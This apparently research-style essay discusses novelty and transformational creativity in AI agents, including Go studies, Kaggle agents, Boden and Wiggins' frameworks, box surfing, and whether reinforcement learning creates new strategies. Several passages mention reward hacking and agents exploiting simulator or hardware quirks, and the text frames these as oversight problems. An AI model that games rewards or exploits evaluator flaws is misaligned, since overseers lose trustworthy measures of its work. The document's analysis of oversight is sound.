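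The word "confident" matters in this definition because an improbable event isn't always surprising. Someone who knows nothing about tokamaks would give a low probability to any particular pattern of coil voltages, because there are so many, but would not be surprised to see one. By contrast, the physicists in Lausanne firmly expected that no controller could hold that plasma for two seconds. Grace and Maher want a creative program to track its confidence so that it can distinguish broken expectations from ignorance.

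An overseer could do the same by writing down a few predictions before a run, with a confidence for each, and checking them afterwards. This takes little effort and would show which expectation failed, which neither a distance nor a number of bits does. It would miss anything the overseer never thought to predict. Grace and Maher also cite a study of architects who kept discovering unintended features in their own sketches and often redefined the design task as a result, much as the tokamak team did.

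### Novelty and quality in professional Go

None of these measures includes value, so whether novel solutions tend to be good is an empirical question. Go has unusually good data on this. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021.

To measure quality, they had KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, simulate 10,000 continuations for each decision. They then compared the winning chances of the human's move with those of KataGo's preferred move and subtracted the difference in percentage points from 100. If KataGo's move would win 52% of the time and the human's 49%, the decision scores 97. To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the database.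 They examined only the first 60 moves and subtracted that move's number from 60, so earlier novel moves score higher. A game with its first novel move at move 10 scores 50.

The quality of play barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs the following year. Novelty rose at the same time, even though every game played adds to the reference set and makes it harder to play a new move early in a game.

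The researchers then asked whether novel moves had improved more than familiar ones, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. The table gives their estimates as percentage-point differences in the chance of winning, with familiar moves played before AI set to zero.

| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

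Before AlphaGo, professionals' novel moves were on average about 0.61 points worse than familiar ones. Afterwards they were only about 0.09 points worse, because novel moves improved far more than familiar ones. Novelty alone was therefore a mild warning sign before AlphaGo and almost uninformative afterwards.

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. When they excluded the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of human moves, the rest showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, where there is little left to memorise because 99% of games are already unprecedented by move 21. Finally, they added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that a copied AI opening would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

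These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they do not establish that novelty caused the better play, and Shin and colleagues leave that open. There is better evidence that access to AI caused it. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly while their peers did. However, the quality of play was measured with KataGo, and players who train with such programs may score higher partly because they have picked up the programs' preferences. KataGo's estimates are still far better than any human's, so this bias probably explains only a small part of the improvement.

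*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) later used the same database and found much less change. It classified 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 by their first two moves. By that measure, AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in how professionals open their games, less pronounced than the surge of new openings in the early twentieth century.

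The two findings are compatible. A game can begin with two conventional stones and depart from all known games at the sixth move. Shin and colleagues would count that game as very novel, but Beheim's measure would miss the novelty. The studies also measure somewhat different things, since Beheim tracks the mix of openings across all games while Shin and colleagues track how soon each game becomes unique. A reader of only one paper could get quite the wrong idea of how much AlphaGo changed human play.

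### Novel attempts that go nowhere

In their main study, from August 2026, Bhushan and colleagues measured novelty and performance in AI agents that wrote machine learning programs for ten past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. Each run lasted up to eight hours and ten "episodes". An episode starts with a new plan and ends with a program that runs and receives a valid score. The reference set for each competition was all the programs that human competitors had published for it, which numbered between 877 and 3,747.

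The study's "H-creativity" score measures historical novelty by combining distance with a language model's judgement. Software first finds the human programs closest to the agent's, comparing summaries so that coding style matters less. OpenAI's GPT-5 then rates from 0 to 4 how far the agent's approach departs from those programs across six aspects, such as the core algorithm and how the program represents its data. An aspect counts as different only if the agent's approach differs from every retrieved human program in that aspect.

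Bhushan and colleagues had a reason not to rely on distance alone, because GPT-5's ratings matched human judgments more closely. They asked three trained annotators to rate how much each of 300 episodes differed from the agent's earlier attempts in the same run. GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the annotators' (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.64 for distance to the single nearest earlier attempt and 0.50 for mean distance to all earlier attempts. People seem to judge novelty by the closest precedent, which favors a small *k*. The annotators did not rate historical novelty, however, so these results support the H-creativity score only indirectly.

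Agents running on GPT-5 had an average novelty of 1.42, compared with 0.74 for human programs that had reached gold-medal level, 0.52 for silver and 0.29 for bronze. Among successful humans, then, the better programs were also more novel. Yet only about 21% of the GPT-5 runs would have earned any medal. Agents running on Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, were about as novel as the gold medallists but performed even worse than the GPT-5 agents. The gap between novelty and performance is more interesting than the medal rates, which are a poor guide to what current agents can achieve because both models date from 2025.

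To interpret the scores, the researchers took programs that agents had written for one competition and scored them against the human programs for another, which used a different kind of data. The agents' programs were sensible solutions to their own task but useless for the other, and they averaged 2.39, the highest average in the study and well above the agents' scores on their actual tasks. Bhushan and colleagues conclude that the agents' novelty was directed at the task. The comparison does rule out that the agents were just producing unrelated code, but part of the novelty may still have been irrelevant, since a program only half suited to its task would presumably also get an intermediate score.

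The researchers looked at 92 episodes that were in the top fifth for H-creativity and the bottom fifth for performance. That number is unremarkable, because if novelty and performance were unrelated, 4% of episodes would fall in both groups by chance, or 96 if the three main set-ups produced their maximum of 2,400 episodes. But in 80 of the 92 cases, the agent went on refining the same approach, and the median change in performance was zero. In the other 12, it switched to a different approach and gained only slightly. Agents were also less likely to abandon an approach after a low-performing episode (6.5% of the time) than after a high-performing one (16.4%), the reverse of what one would want.

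In one run on recognising diseases in photographs of cassava leaves, the agent reached the maximum H-creativity score of 4 by its fourth episode. It kept refining that approach until the run ended and got the same accuracy six times in a row. An overseer who saw only the novelty score would have considered this one of the most promising attempts in the study.

Before trusting a novelty score, overseers can apply the wrong-problem test to it by scoring some competent solutions to a different task, along with some noise. If a new solution scores no higher than these, its score is no reason to think it promising.

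## Exploratory and transformational novelty

A novelty score measures how far a solution lies from known ones, or how improbable it was, but not whether it follows the accepted approach to the problem. A Go player can open with a sequence that nobody has played before but any teacher would approve of, whereas AlphaGo's Move 37 broke a convention that teachers pass on to beginners. Margaret Boden drew this distinction for human creativity, and other researchers later formalized it and applied it to reinforcement learning.

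### Boden's three types

Boden distinguished combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Krenn's ten-dimensional quantum state is arguably an example, since it came from applying a technique from the early 1990s to a kind of entanglement nobody had used it on before.

Boden defined exploratory and transformational creativity in terms of a conceptual space, the set of solutions that an accepted way of approaching a problem allows. Exploratory creativity finds new solutions inside that space and, in the most interesting cases, discovers its limits. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules that define the space, allowing solutions that nobody could have reached under the old rules.

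Boden's standard example is August Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Chemists had assumed that carbon atoms join up in chains, so their rules left out rings. Boden called such rules "enabling constraints" because, as *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) explains, they determine which ideas people in a field can make sense of.

Boden regarded transformation as the deepest form of creativity. It matters to overseers because they usually designed their tests around the rules it changes.

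### The Creative Systems Framework

Critics sometimes dismissed Boden's account as vague because it did not say exactly what defines a conceptual space. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, gave it a mathematical form, now known as the Creative Systems Framework. Ritchie, in *A closer look at creativity as search*, later closed some gaps and simplified the notation. Ritchie's version has these parts:

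- The universe *U* contains every possible concept, where a "concept" can be anything from a theorem to the design of a food mixer. Each system works within some part of the universe, *P*, such as all finite sequences of words.
- The acceptability function *N* gives each concept in *P* a number from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the norms of its kind.
- The evaluation function *V* gives each concept a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is.
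- The traversal strategy *Q* is the search method. It takes the list of concepts found so far and produces a new list, and it may use *N* and *V* to do so.

The conceptual space *C* is then the set of concepts whose acceptability exceeds a threshold α:

*C* = {*c* in *P* : *N*(*c*) > α}

Wiggins set the threshold at 0.5. Ritchie illustrates the parts with McGonagall, a program that writes poems. Acceptability requires the program's texts to be grammatical, evaluation scores them for rhythm and closeness to an intended meaning, and the traversal strategy is the evolutionary search that finds them. Grammatical doggerel would have high acceptability and low value.

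Boden had not separated the rules that define a conceptual space from the methods people use to move around in it. Wiggins shows why this matters by comparing an expert organist, who can harmonise a hymn tune in the style of Bach at first sight, with a student who struggles to do it at all. Both know the rules of the style, so they share a conceptual space, but the organist's traversal strategy reaches more of it.

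A traversal strategy can also reach concepts outside the conceptual space, which Wiggins calls aberration. He chose the negative word to reflect the hostility that changes to an accepted style often meet. An aberration is perfect if all the concepts found outside the space are valuable, productive if only some are, and pointless if none are. The tokamak controller's use of the wrong coils was an aberration by the standards of the physicists in Lausanne. Its value depends on whether *V* measures only the stability of the plasma or also the strain on the machine.

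Wiggins uses "uninspiration" for a system's failure to find anything valuable, and distinguishes three causes, each with its own remedy. In hopeless uninspiration, nothing in the universe is valuable, so only the designer can fix the failure, by redefining the problem. In conceptual uninspiration, the conceptual space contains nothing valuable, and someone has to change the rules of acceptability or the standard of value. In generative uninspiration, the search method fails to reach anything valuable, and the usual remedy is to change it.

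### Transformation as exploration one level up

Wiggins's main result is that transformation is itself a kind of exploration, because the rules of a creative system can be searched just as poems or molecules can. We can describe a second system, one level up, whose "concepts" are triples (*N*, *V*, *Q*), each of which specifies a complete system at the level below. This upper system has its own acceptability function, evaluation function and traversal strategy. When it moves to a triple with a different *N*, the conceptual space below changes.

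In Kekulé's case, the lower level consists of candidate structures for benzene, and the upper level consists of candidate rules about structures, such as "chains only" or "chains and rings". Wiggins judges a new set of rules by whether it allows at least one new concept that the existing evaluation function rates as valuable. "Chains and rings" passed this test because chemists judged a structure by whether it explained their data, regardless of its shape.

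This result makes transformation look less special than Boden thought. Under Ritchie's definition, changing the acceptability of a single concept is enough to transform the space. Wiggins notes that adding one unremarkable concept to a space may matter less than finding a very well-hidden one already inside it. He also allows for a change to the traversal strategy alone, which can bring existing parts of the space within an agent's reach. He considers this a smaller transformation because it changes one agent's technique but not the shared rules. He concedes that an outside observer often could not tell these events apart.

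Wiggins adds that a creator can search among sets of rules only if it is aware, in some sense, of the rules it is following. This condition is hard for many programs to meet. If a creator breaks a rule by accident, Wiggins would call the result serendipitous creativity instead. An evolutionary algorithm that randomly rewires circuits has no representation of the rules of circuit design. By this standard it cannot transform those rules, however strange its circuits are, although the engineers who study the circuits can.

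### Applying the framework to reinforcement learning

In *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes*, Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024) translated the framework into reinforcement learning terms. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It specifies the states, actions and rewards, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state. The translation depends on what counts as a "concept". Lahikainen and colleagues listed eleven candidates, from single actions to whole learning algorithms, and worked out three in detail.

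| A concept is a | The conceptual space contains | Value is | Can the agent change the space? | Aberration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | every state the task allows | the agent's estimate of the state's future reward | No | Impossible |
| Transition (state, action, next state) | transitions with a probability above α | the reward for the transition | Yes, if a transition crosses α | The agent experiences a transition with a probability of α or less |
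| Trajectory | trajectories with a probability above α | the agent's estimate of the final state's future reward | Yes, if a trajectory crosses α | The agent experiences a trajectory with a probability of α or less |

In the state version, an agent can never transform its space, because it cannot add states to its own task. Lahikainen and colleagues see this as a conflict with Boden's theory. They suggest that using the agent's current model of the possible states, instead of the true set, could resolve the conflict. In the other two versions, the agent's policy helps determine the space. This fits Boden's idea of a conceptual space as a style of thinking, since a policy is roughly an agent's style of acting.

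Suppose an agent makes three choices in a row, each from ten actions, and the environment always responds to an action in the same way. Before training, the agent chooses at random, so each action has a probability of 0.1. Only one sequence of three actions earns a reward. With α = 0.01, the probability of that trajectory is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

which puts it outside the conceptual space. If the agent stumbles on it, that is an aberration. Training then raises the probability of the right action to 0.9 at each step, and the trajectory's probability becomes

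0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

which puts it inside. The policy has changed, the space has changed with it, and the new member is valuable, so the trajectory version counts this as transformational creativity.

This change in the space may be nothing more than ordinary learning, much like a rat learning to take three turns in a maze. Before training, each of the 1,000 possible three-step trajectories had a probability of 0.001, so the space contained none of them. The space would also have changed if the agent had learned to do anything else reliably.

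The other two versions classify the same training run differently. In the transition version, each rewarded transition was inside the space from the start, because its probability was already 0.1, well above the threshold. After training, the nine other actions at each step share the remaining 0.1, or about 0.011 each, so they stay inside too. Training therefore leaves the transition space unchanged, and the state space cannot change. An earlier mapping, from 2016, treated whole policies as the concepts, which makes training a search through policies and therefore exploration. Lahikainen and colleagues set that version aside because it resembles Wiggins's upper level.

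The trajectory version has another problem with long tasks. If each step has a probability of 0.9, the probability of the agent's most likely trajectory falls below 0.01 after 44 steps, so even a well-practised routine would count as an aberration. A trajectory can also be improbable because of an unusual event in the environment, even when the agent behaves as it usually does. Lahikainen and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to future work.

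All three versions derive value from the rewards or from the agent's own estimate of them, so none distinguishes value from score. A reward-hacking strategy would therefore count as valuable, and learning it could count as transformational creativity.

### The overseer's conceptual space

The trajectory version gives odd results for oversight because its conceptual space describes what the agent is likely to do, while an overseer needs to know whether a solution fits the way people approach the problem. This requires a second acceptability function, based on the overseer's norms, which defines a second conceptual space. We can then classify the same solution against both spaces.

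The framework allows for this. For Wiggins, everyone working in a field agrees on the acceptability rules, whereas the traversal strategy belongs to a particular agent. Ritchie distinguishes between assessing a system with its own internal functions and assessing it with external ones, such as human judgments. Kantosalo and Toivonen (2016) extended the framework to a person and a program taking turns on the same artefact, and treated each as a complete creative system.

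Two spaces give four combinations:

| | Inside the overseer's space | Outside the overseer's space |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the agent's space** | Exploratory for both | Exploratory for the agent, transformational for the overseer if accepted |
| **Outside the agent's space** | Transformational for the agent, familiar in kind to the overseer | Transformational for both if accepted |

*Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Gizzi, Nair and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that belongs in the lower left cell. The robot is in a room of nine squares, with a box in front of the exit. It can move around and push the box to an empty square. Its goal is to leave the room with the lights off, but the lights stay off only while something holds down a switch on the floor. No plan made from its known actions can achieve this, so the robot is in a state of conceptual uninspiration.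 It has to discover that it can push the box onto the switch, which is a new kind of action for the robot but obvious to anyone watching.

The upper right cell matters most for oversight. An agent can find a solution by its usual methods, in a way that is routine for the agent, while the overseer has no accepted category for the result.

A solution outside the overseer's space is at first an aberration. Wiggins argues that if the audience accepts it, they should revise the rules of acceptability to include it, and if they don't, someone should change the agent's technique so that it stops producing such solutions. Go players responded to Move 37 in the first way, and the physicists in Lausanne responded to the coil strategy in the second.

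To make this choice, an overseer must know which rules can change. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a method for creative reasoning in language models, treats transformation as changing a problem's mutable rules while keeping the task's immutable requirements. Overseers could sort their own rules the same way, but they might misclassify some. In the tokamak example, "use each coil for its usual purpose" sounds like an engineering habit and could easily be listed as mutable, but it also prevented damage. An overseer should therefore find out why people adopted a rule before relaxing it.

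### Move 37

If the conceptual space of Go is the set of legal moves, Move 37 was exploratory for everybody. *What Does It Mean For a Computer Program To Be Creative?* (Davies, 2011) defends exploratory creativity with an example from chess. Human players search the same space of moves as chess programs, so if creativity required expanding that space, no human could be creative at chess either.

Go players also share a narrower space of moves that they consider reasonable, and Move 37 was outside it. AlphaGo estimated the probability that a human would play the move at 1 in 10,000, which is one hundredth of the 0.01 threshold used above. In effect, AlphaGo contained an approximate model of its overseers' conceptual space and played a move outside that space because its search favoured it.

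Move 37 was therefore exploratory for AlphaGo but transformational for professional players, though only modestly, because they gave up just one convention about where to play a shoulder hit. They still judged the move by whether it helped to win the game, so the standard of value stayed the same, as it did with Kekulé's ring.

### Box surfing

In 2019 the AI company OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders had to stay out of the seekers' line of sight. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, but they received no direct reward for doing so. Whenever one team found a successful strategy, the other was under pressure to counter it.

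*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports that as many as six strategies emerged in this way. At first the seekers chased the hiders. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from the objects around them. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to the shelter and climb in. The hiders then moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there.

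*Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), an article in Quanta Magazine, reports that the first four strategies did not surprise the researchers, who suspected that no new ones would emerge. But after a total of about 380 million games, the seekers began to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The researchers called this box surfing. KDnuggets' *OpenAI Tried to Train AI Agents to Play Hide-And-Seek* (2019) explains that it worked because the simulator let an agent move with a box even when the agent was not standing on the ground. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter.

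In the trajectory version of the mapping, each of these strategies could count as a transformation, since each involved behaviour that was once very improbable. It is more useful to compare the strategies with the researchers' conceptual space. Shelters and ramps fit their idea of the game, but riding a box did not. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* acknowledges that the researchers did not know their environment supported some of the strategies.

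Box surfing was a new combination of movements the seekers already had, but the researchers learned from it that a ramp in the simulated world can still be useful after it is locked away, contrary to what they had assumed. The suggestion to define the space by a model of the possible states is helpful here, because the agents stayed within the true set of states while leaving the set the researchers had in mind. This does not settle whether the researchers should accept box surfing, which one could regard as either ingenious tool use or a fault in the simulator.

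### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an evolutionary search that rewired a network of transistors on a real circuit board. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. One of the evolved circuits worked as a radio receiver and got its repeating signal from the radio waves of nearby computers instead of generating it.

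A radio needs an antenna, but none of the parts was meant to be one. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) reports that, after exhaustive testing, the researchers found that a long track on the circuit board was acting as the antenna. Bird thought a single mutation had probably made the circuit sensitive to radio frequencies.

For the evolutionary algorithm, this circuit was one of the many patterns of connections it could try. Engineers, however, assume that an oscillator generates its own signal, that a track on a board is a wire, and that the computer on the next bench isn't part of the circuit. They would have to give up all of these assumptions to accept the evolved circuit. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a solution that was exploratory for the search but lay outside its overseers' conceptual space.

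Unlike Move 37, the circuit did poorly by the overseers' existing standard of value, because an oscillator that depends on a nearby computer is not much use away from that computer. By Wiggins's test, a rule change that admits only this circuit would not be a valuable transformation. The circuit was more valuable as evidence about sensors, which is how Bird and Layzell used it.

FoAM's *adaptive machines* page reproduces Bird and Layzell's explanation of how a search can construct a new sensor. The device must operate in the real world, its parts must respond to many kinds of stimulus, and the experimenter must not restrict each part to a fixed role. Bird and Layzell argue that simulations can hardly meet these conditions. In the framework's terms, a simulator limits the part of the universe that a search can reach. A search cannot find a radio in a simulator that doesn't model radio waves,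 although box surfing shows that a simulator can have unexpected possibilities of its own.

### Does the boundary depend on the description?

All three cases counted as exploratory under one description and as something more under another. Critics of Boden's distinction see this dependence on description as its main weakness. Wiggins himself calls the boundary between the two types "ill-defined", at least as Boden drew it.

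Johnson, in *Search and notions of creativity*, gives the example of a program that searches for melodies in a single key. If we let it change key halfway through a melody, we have transformed its space, unless we had described the space as "all melodies" from the start. We can keep enlarging the description until every creative act counts as exploring what is physically possible, and then nothing is transformational. Johnson doubts this last step is useful, because nobody can imagine searching such a space. He also suggests that building a vocabulary of useful parts within a large fixed space may deserve to be called "transformational" more than a dull change to a trivial space does.

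We can reasonably answer the first of these worries by using the overseer's space. Overseers work with a particular description of the problem, and no engineer uses the set of all physically possible circuits to decide what to test. We can therefore ask whether a solution falls outside that description. The answer will still be relative to the description, just as historical novelty is relative to a dated reference set. Different overseers may also disagree, as a Go teacher and a beginner would about Move 37.

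Another reply is to give up the boundary. In the 2026 conference paper *Transformation Is All You Need*, Luke and Cronin argue that a benzene ring was always valid for Kekulé, but so unusual that he was unlikely to think of it. They replace the acceptability rules with the probability that an agent will discover each solution, given what it has already found. Transformation then means changing those probabilities by finding a new way to organise the problem. On this view, it happens all the time in everyday life, such as when a trainer tells people to hold a golf club as if they were holding a bird.

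This describes human discovery better than a list of forbidden ideas does. But if any change in the probabilities counts, so does every step of reinforcement learning, and the problem with the three-step agent returns. Luke and Cronin avoid this by describing a separate, slower search that starts when an agent is stuck. Overseers still need a cutoff, because they have to decide which solutions to send for closer study.

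### Transformation without novelty

Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024) prove in *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* that something does not always have to be new to change a conceptual space. They begin with a customer in a record shop who wants to explain a genre called "grey music" to the assistant. The customer names one song after another, and after each song the assistant may revise a set of rules for what belongs to the genre. They call a song novel if the customer has not named it before, and transformative if it makes the assistant change the rules.

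Novelty is not sufficient for transformation because some learners ignore new evidence. An assistant who gives the same rules whatever the customer says will hear many new songs and never change them. A good learner can also stop changing the rules, because if the genre is infinite and the assistant has found the right rules, the assistant will keep hearing new songs but should keep the same rules.

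Novelty is not necessary either, because a repeated example can change a learner's rules. Espírito Santo and colleagues describe a learner that records its confidence in its current rules, lowers that confidence after each mismatch and changes the rules when the confidence reaches zero. The example that brings its confidence to zero could be one it has already seen. But they also prove that if a learner's rules depend only on which examples it has seen, and not on their order or how often each appeared, only a novel example can change them.

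The proofs are correct, but they rely on very permissive definitions. A song counts as novel if it is not identical to an earlier one, and any edit to the text of the rules counts as a transformation, even a note about confidence. I would not conclude that novelty and transformation are unrelated in practice. Transformation is a change in an observer, which is the useful point for oversight. An overseer could dismiss an odd solution as a fluke the first time and change their idea of the task only when a second run produces it again, by which time the solution is no longer new.

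Espírito Santo and colleagues also note that in real cases it is a matter of judgment where preparation ends and exploration begins. So we can distinguish transformation from well-prepared exploration, including in the case of the three-step agent, only if we fix a starting point. Almost everything a trained agent does is transformational for the agent if we fix that point before training, and almost nothing is if we fix it after. For the overseer, a sensible starting point is the moment just before they see the solution.

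### Testing for transformation

Franceschelli and Musolesi call testing for transformational creativity in AI agents "an open, and potentially unsolvable, problem". One existing method trains a system on examples in a space with *n* dimensions and then checks whether it can extend them to a space with *n* + 1. But someone has to design the larger space, and that is already a transformational task. They think the purest cases can be recognized only as they occur, for instance if an agent invents a new programming paradigm or a new kind of geometry.

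They also argue that agents built on language models do not reach this level, because they choose their actions by predicting what is likely in human text. The van der Schaar Lab's *Creativity in Machine Learning*, which introduces a 2026 white paper, similarly argues that current models recombine and explore well but struggle to reformulate a problem. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) adds that some systems described as transformational have not met Boden's definition.

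The argument from prediction is weaker than it looks. Franceschelli and Musolesi allow an exception for models that further training has pushed away from human patterns, which reinforcement learning can do. AlphaGo also contained a model that predicted human moves, but it still played Move 37. The paper cites results from GPT-5.2 as evidence about agents, and newer models have since overtaken those results.

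It is easier to test whether a solution is transformational for a particular overseer. Before a run, the overseer can include the rules they expect any solution to follow in their written predictions. Afterwards, someone checks whether the solution breaks one of these rules and whether the overseer would drop that rule after understanding the solution. This test doesn't require an *n* + 1-dimensional space or a theory of what happened inside the agent.

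Like any list of predictions, this one will have gaps. Probably nobody at OpenAI wrote down that seekers would not ride on boxes, and an engineer would be unlikely to specify that an oscillator must not pick up signals from a nearby computer. But a written list at least stops people from later convincing themselves that they never assumed the rules on it.

Researchers in computational creativity have paid surprisingly little attention to transformational creativity. Luke and Cronin reviewed 755 papers from the field's main conference between 2010 and 2025. The word "transformational" appeared in 79 of them, and only 37, about 5%, discussed transformational creativity more than in passing. That share fell by half in the more recent years.

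Luke and Cronin want the field to make transformation its main subject, hoping this will inspire better algorithms. They admit that it may not, because people may need to change their point of view mostly due to limited memory and strong biases, which may affect computers much less. If so, an agent could often use plain search to reach a solution that its overseers can accept only after changing how they think about the problem.

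## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new strategies

The inspiring set of a language model is too large to list, but researchers can instead compare the model's outputs with what the same model could produce before reinforcement learning. Developers first train a model to predict text. They then often give it problems with checkable answers, let it attempt each one several times, and adjust it so that the successful attempts become more likely. Researchers call this second stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they call the model that enters it the base model.

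Models trained with reinforcement learning score much higher than their base models in mathematics and programming. Either the training creates solutions that the base model could not produce, or it makes the base model's rare solutions common.

Whether reinforcement learning creates new strategies or mostly makes rare ones common affects what an overseer can learn before a training run starts. If it mostly makes rare solutions common, the overseer can sample the base model thousands of times, run the evaluator on the results and look at what scores well. This would reveal much of what training will reinforce, including reward hacking. If training creates new strategies, the samples won't contain them.

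### Reach depends on the sampling budget

Researchers usually measure what a model can reach with pass@k. If each of the *k* samples is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A solution that a model produces with probability 0.001 will almost never appear in a single attempt, but it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of appearing at least once in 1,024 samples. If training raises the probability to 0.2, someone who tests the model before and after training will see pass@16 rise from 1.6% to 97%, and could easily conclude that the model has learned something new.

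Failing to find a solution by sampling is weak evidence that the model cannot produce it. If 1,024 samples contain no success, the overseer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of success is below about 0.3% per sample. A solution with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly not appear among them.

No finite number of samples can prove that a base model could never produce a given solution. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concede that even random choices of tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, would eventually produce a correct solution. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, the probability of randomly producing a particular 100-token solution is 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰, so this possibility has no practical value. A claim that a solution is outside the base model's reach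 therefore applies only to a stated number of samples. It also depends on the maximum answer length and the sampling settings, which often exclude the least likely tokens at every step.

### Evidence that training makes rare solutions common

Yue and colleagues started the current debate in April 2025. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using several model families with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

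Reinforcement learning seemed to narrow the range of problems a model could solve. In one run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could.

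A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. There is less evidence for their claim that the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model. They found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked only two problems.

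The learning rule helps to explain these results. Most of the studies here use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at a problem, gives each a reward *r* of 1 or 0, and computes an "advantage":

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In a group of eight attempts with one success, the success has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure has one of about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A solution that the model produces with probability 0.001 per attempt appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

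In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the range of problems a model can solve. They found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, had a teacher model write worked solutions for 20 of them, and trained the model on these solutions before reinforcement learning. They ran three rounds of this on each of five models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by 0.5 points, while the new method raised it by 9.8. The models learned to solve new problems, but the ideas they had lacked came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues likewise found that imitating a stronger model extends what a model can solve.

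Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when they sampled it 64 times on each problem.

This result is less decisive than it sounds because the cases were easy. The base model already had an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt, and even a solution with a probability of only 10% turns up at least once in 64 samples 99.9% of the time. The result shows that getting a problem wrong before training and right afterward is poor evidence of a new ability, but it doesn't show what happens on problems the base model almost never solves.

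Du and colleagues also found that much of the early gain in a similar model came from better formatting. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 17.5%, while accuracy ignoring format changed much less. They got about the same improvement without training by amplifying a few of the base model's internal features, mostly ones related to formatting. Comparisons between a base model and its trained version should therefore use a grader that doesn't penalize formatting errors.

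If training mainly makes rare solutions common, it should be possible to forecast a trained model's scores from its base model. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, tried this on mathematics, science and instruction-following tests. They looked for a simple rule of the form

*N*(base) ≈ α × *N*(trained)^β

which converts a number of attempts by the trained model into the number the base model needs for the same pass@k. The method also chooses how to sample the base model, and α and β vary with the task and the model. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the forecasts missed by 3.4 percentage points on average. The error was 4.2 points when the researchers used no trained version of the model in question, and 5.1 when they used no trained models at all.

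Such a forecast would help an overseer, but it covers only the score. A pass@k curve averages results over a whole benchmark, so two models can have the same curve while solving different problems in different ways. Sun and colleagues tested no more than 16 attempts per problem, and they caution against treating the rule as a general predictor.

### Evidence that training builds new strategies

To show that a strategy is new, researchers need to know what the model was already trained on, which is rarely possible with commercial models. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on data they generated. The data came from an invented grammar of 20 letters, each of which can expand into certain strings. For example, *b* can expand to *dff*, and *dff* can contract back to *b*. They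 trained the model on long chains of these single steps in both directions.

During reinforcement learning, the researchers rewarded the model for contracting a given string to the right letter. Answers could be at most 256 tokens long. On the harder problems, even the shortest solution that took one step at a time exceeded this limit, so the model needed shortcuts. At the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. The trained model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on the three easier levels.

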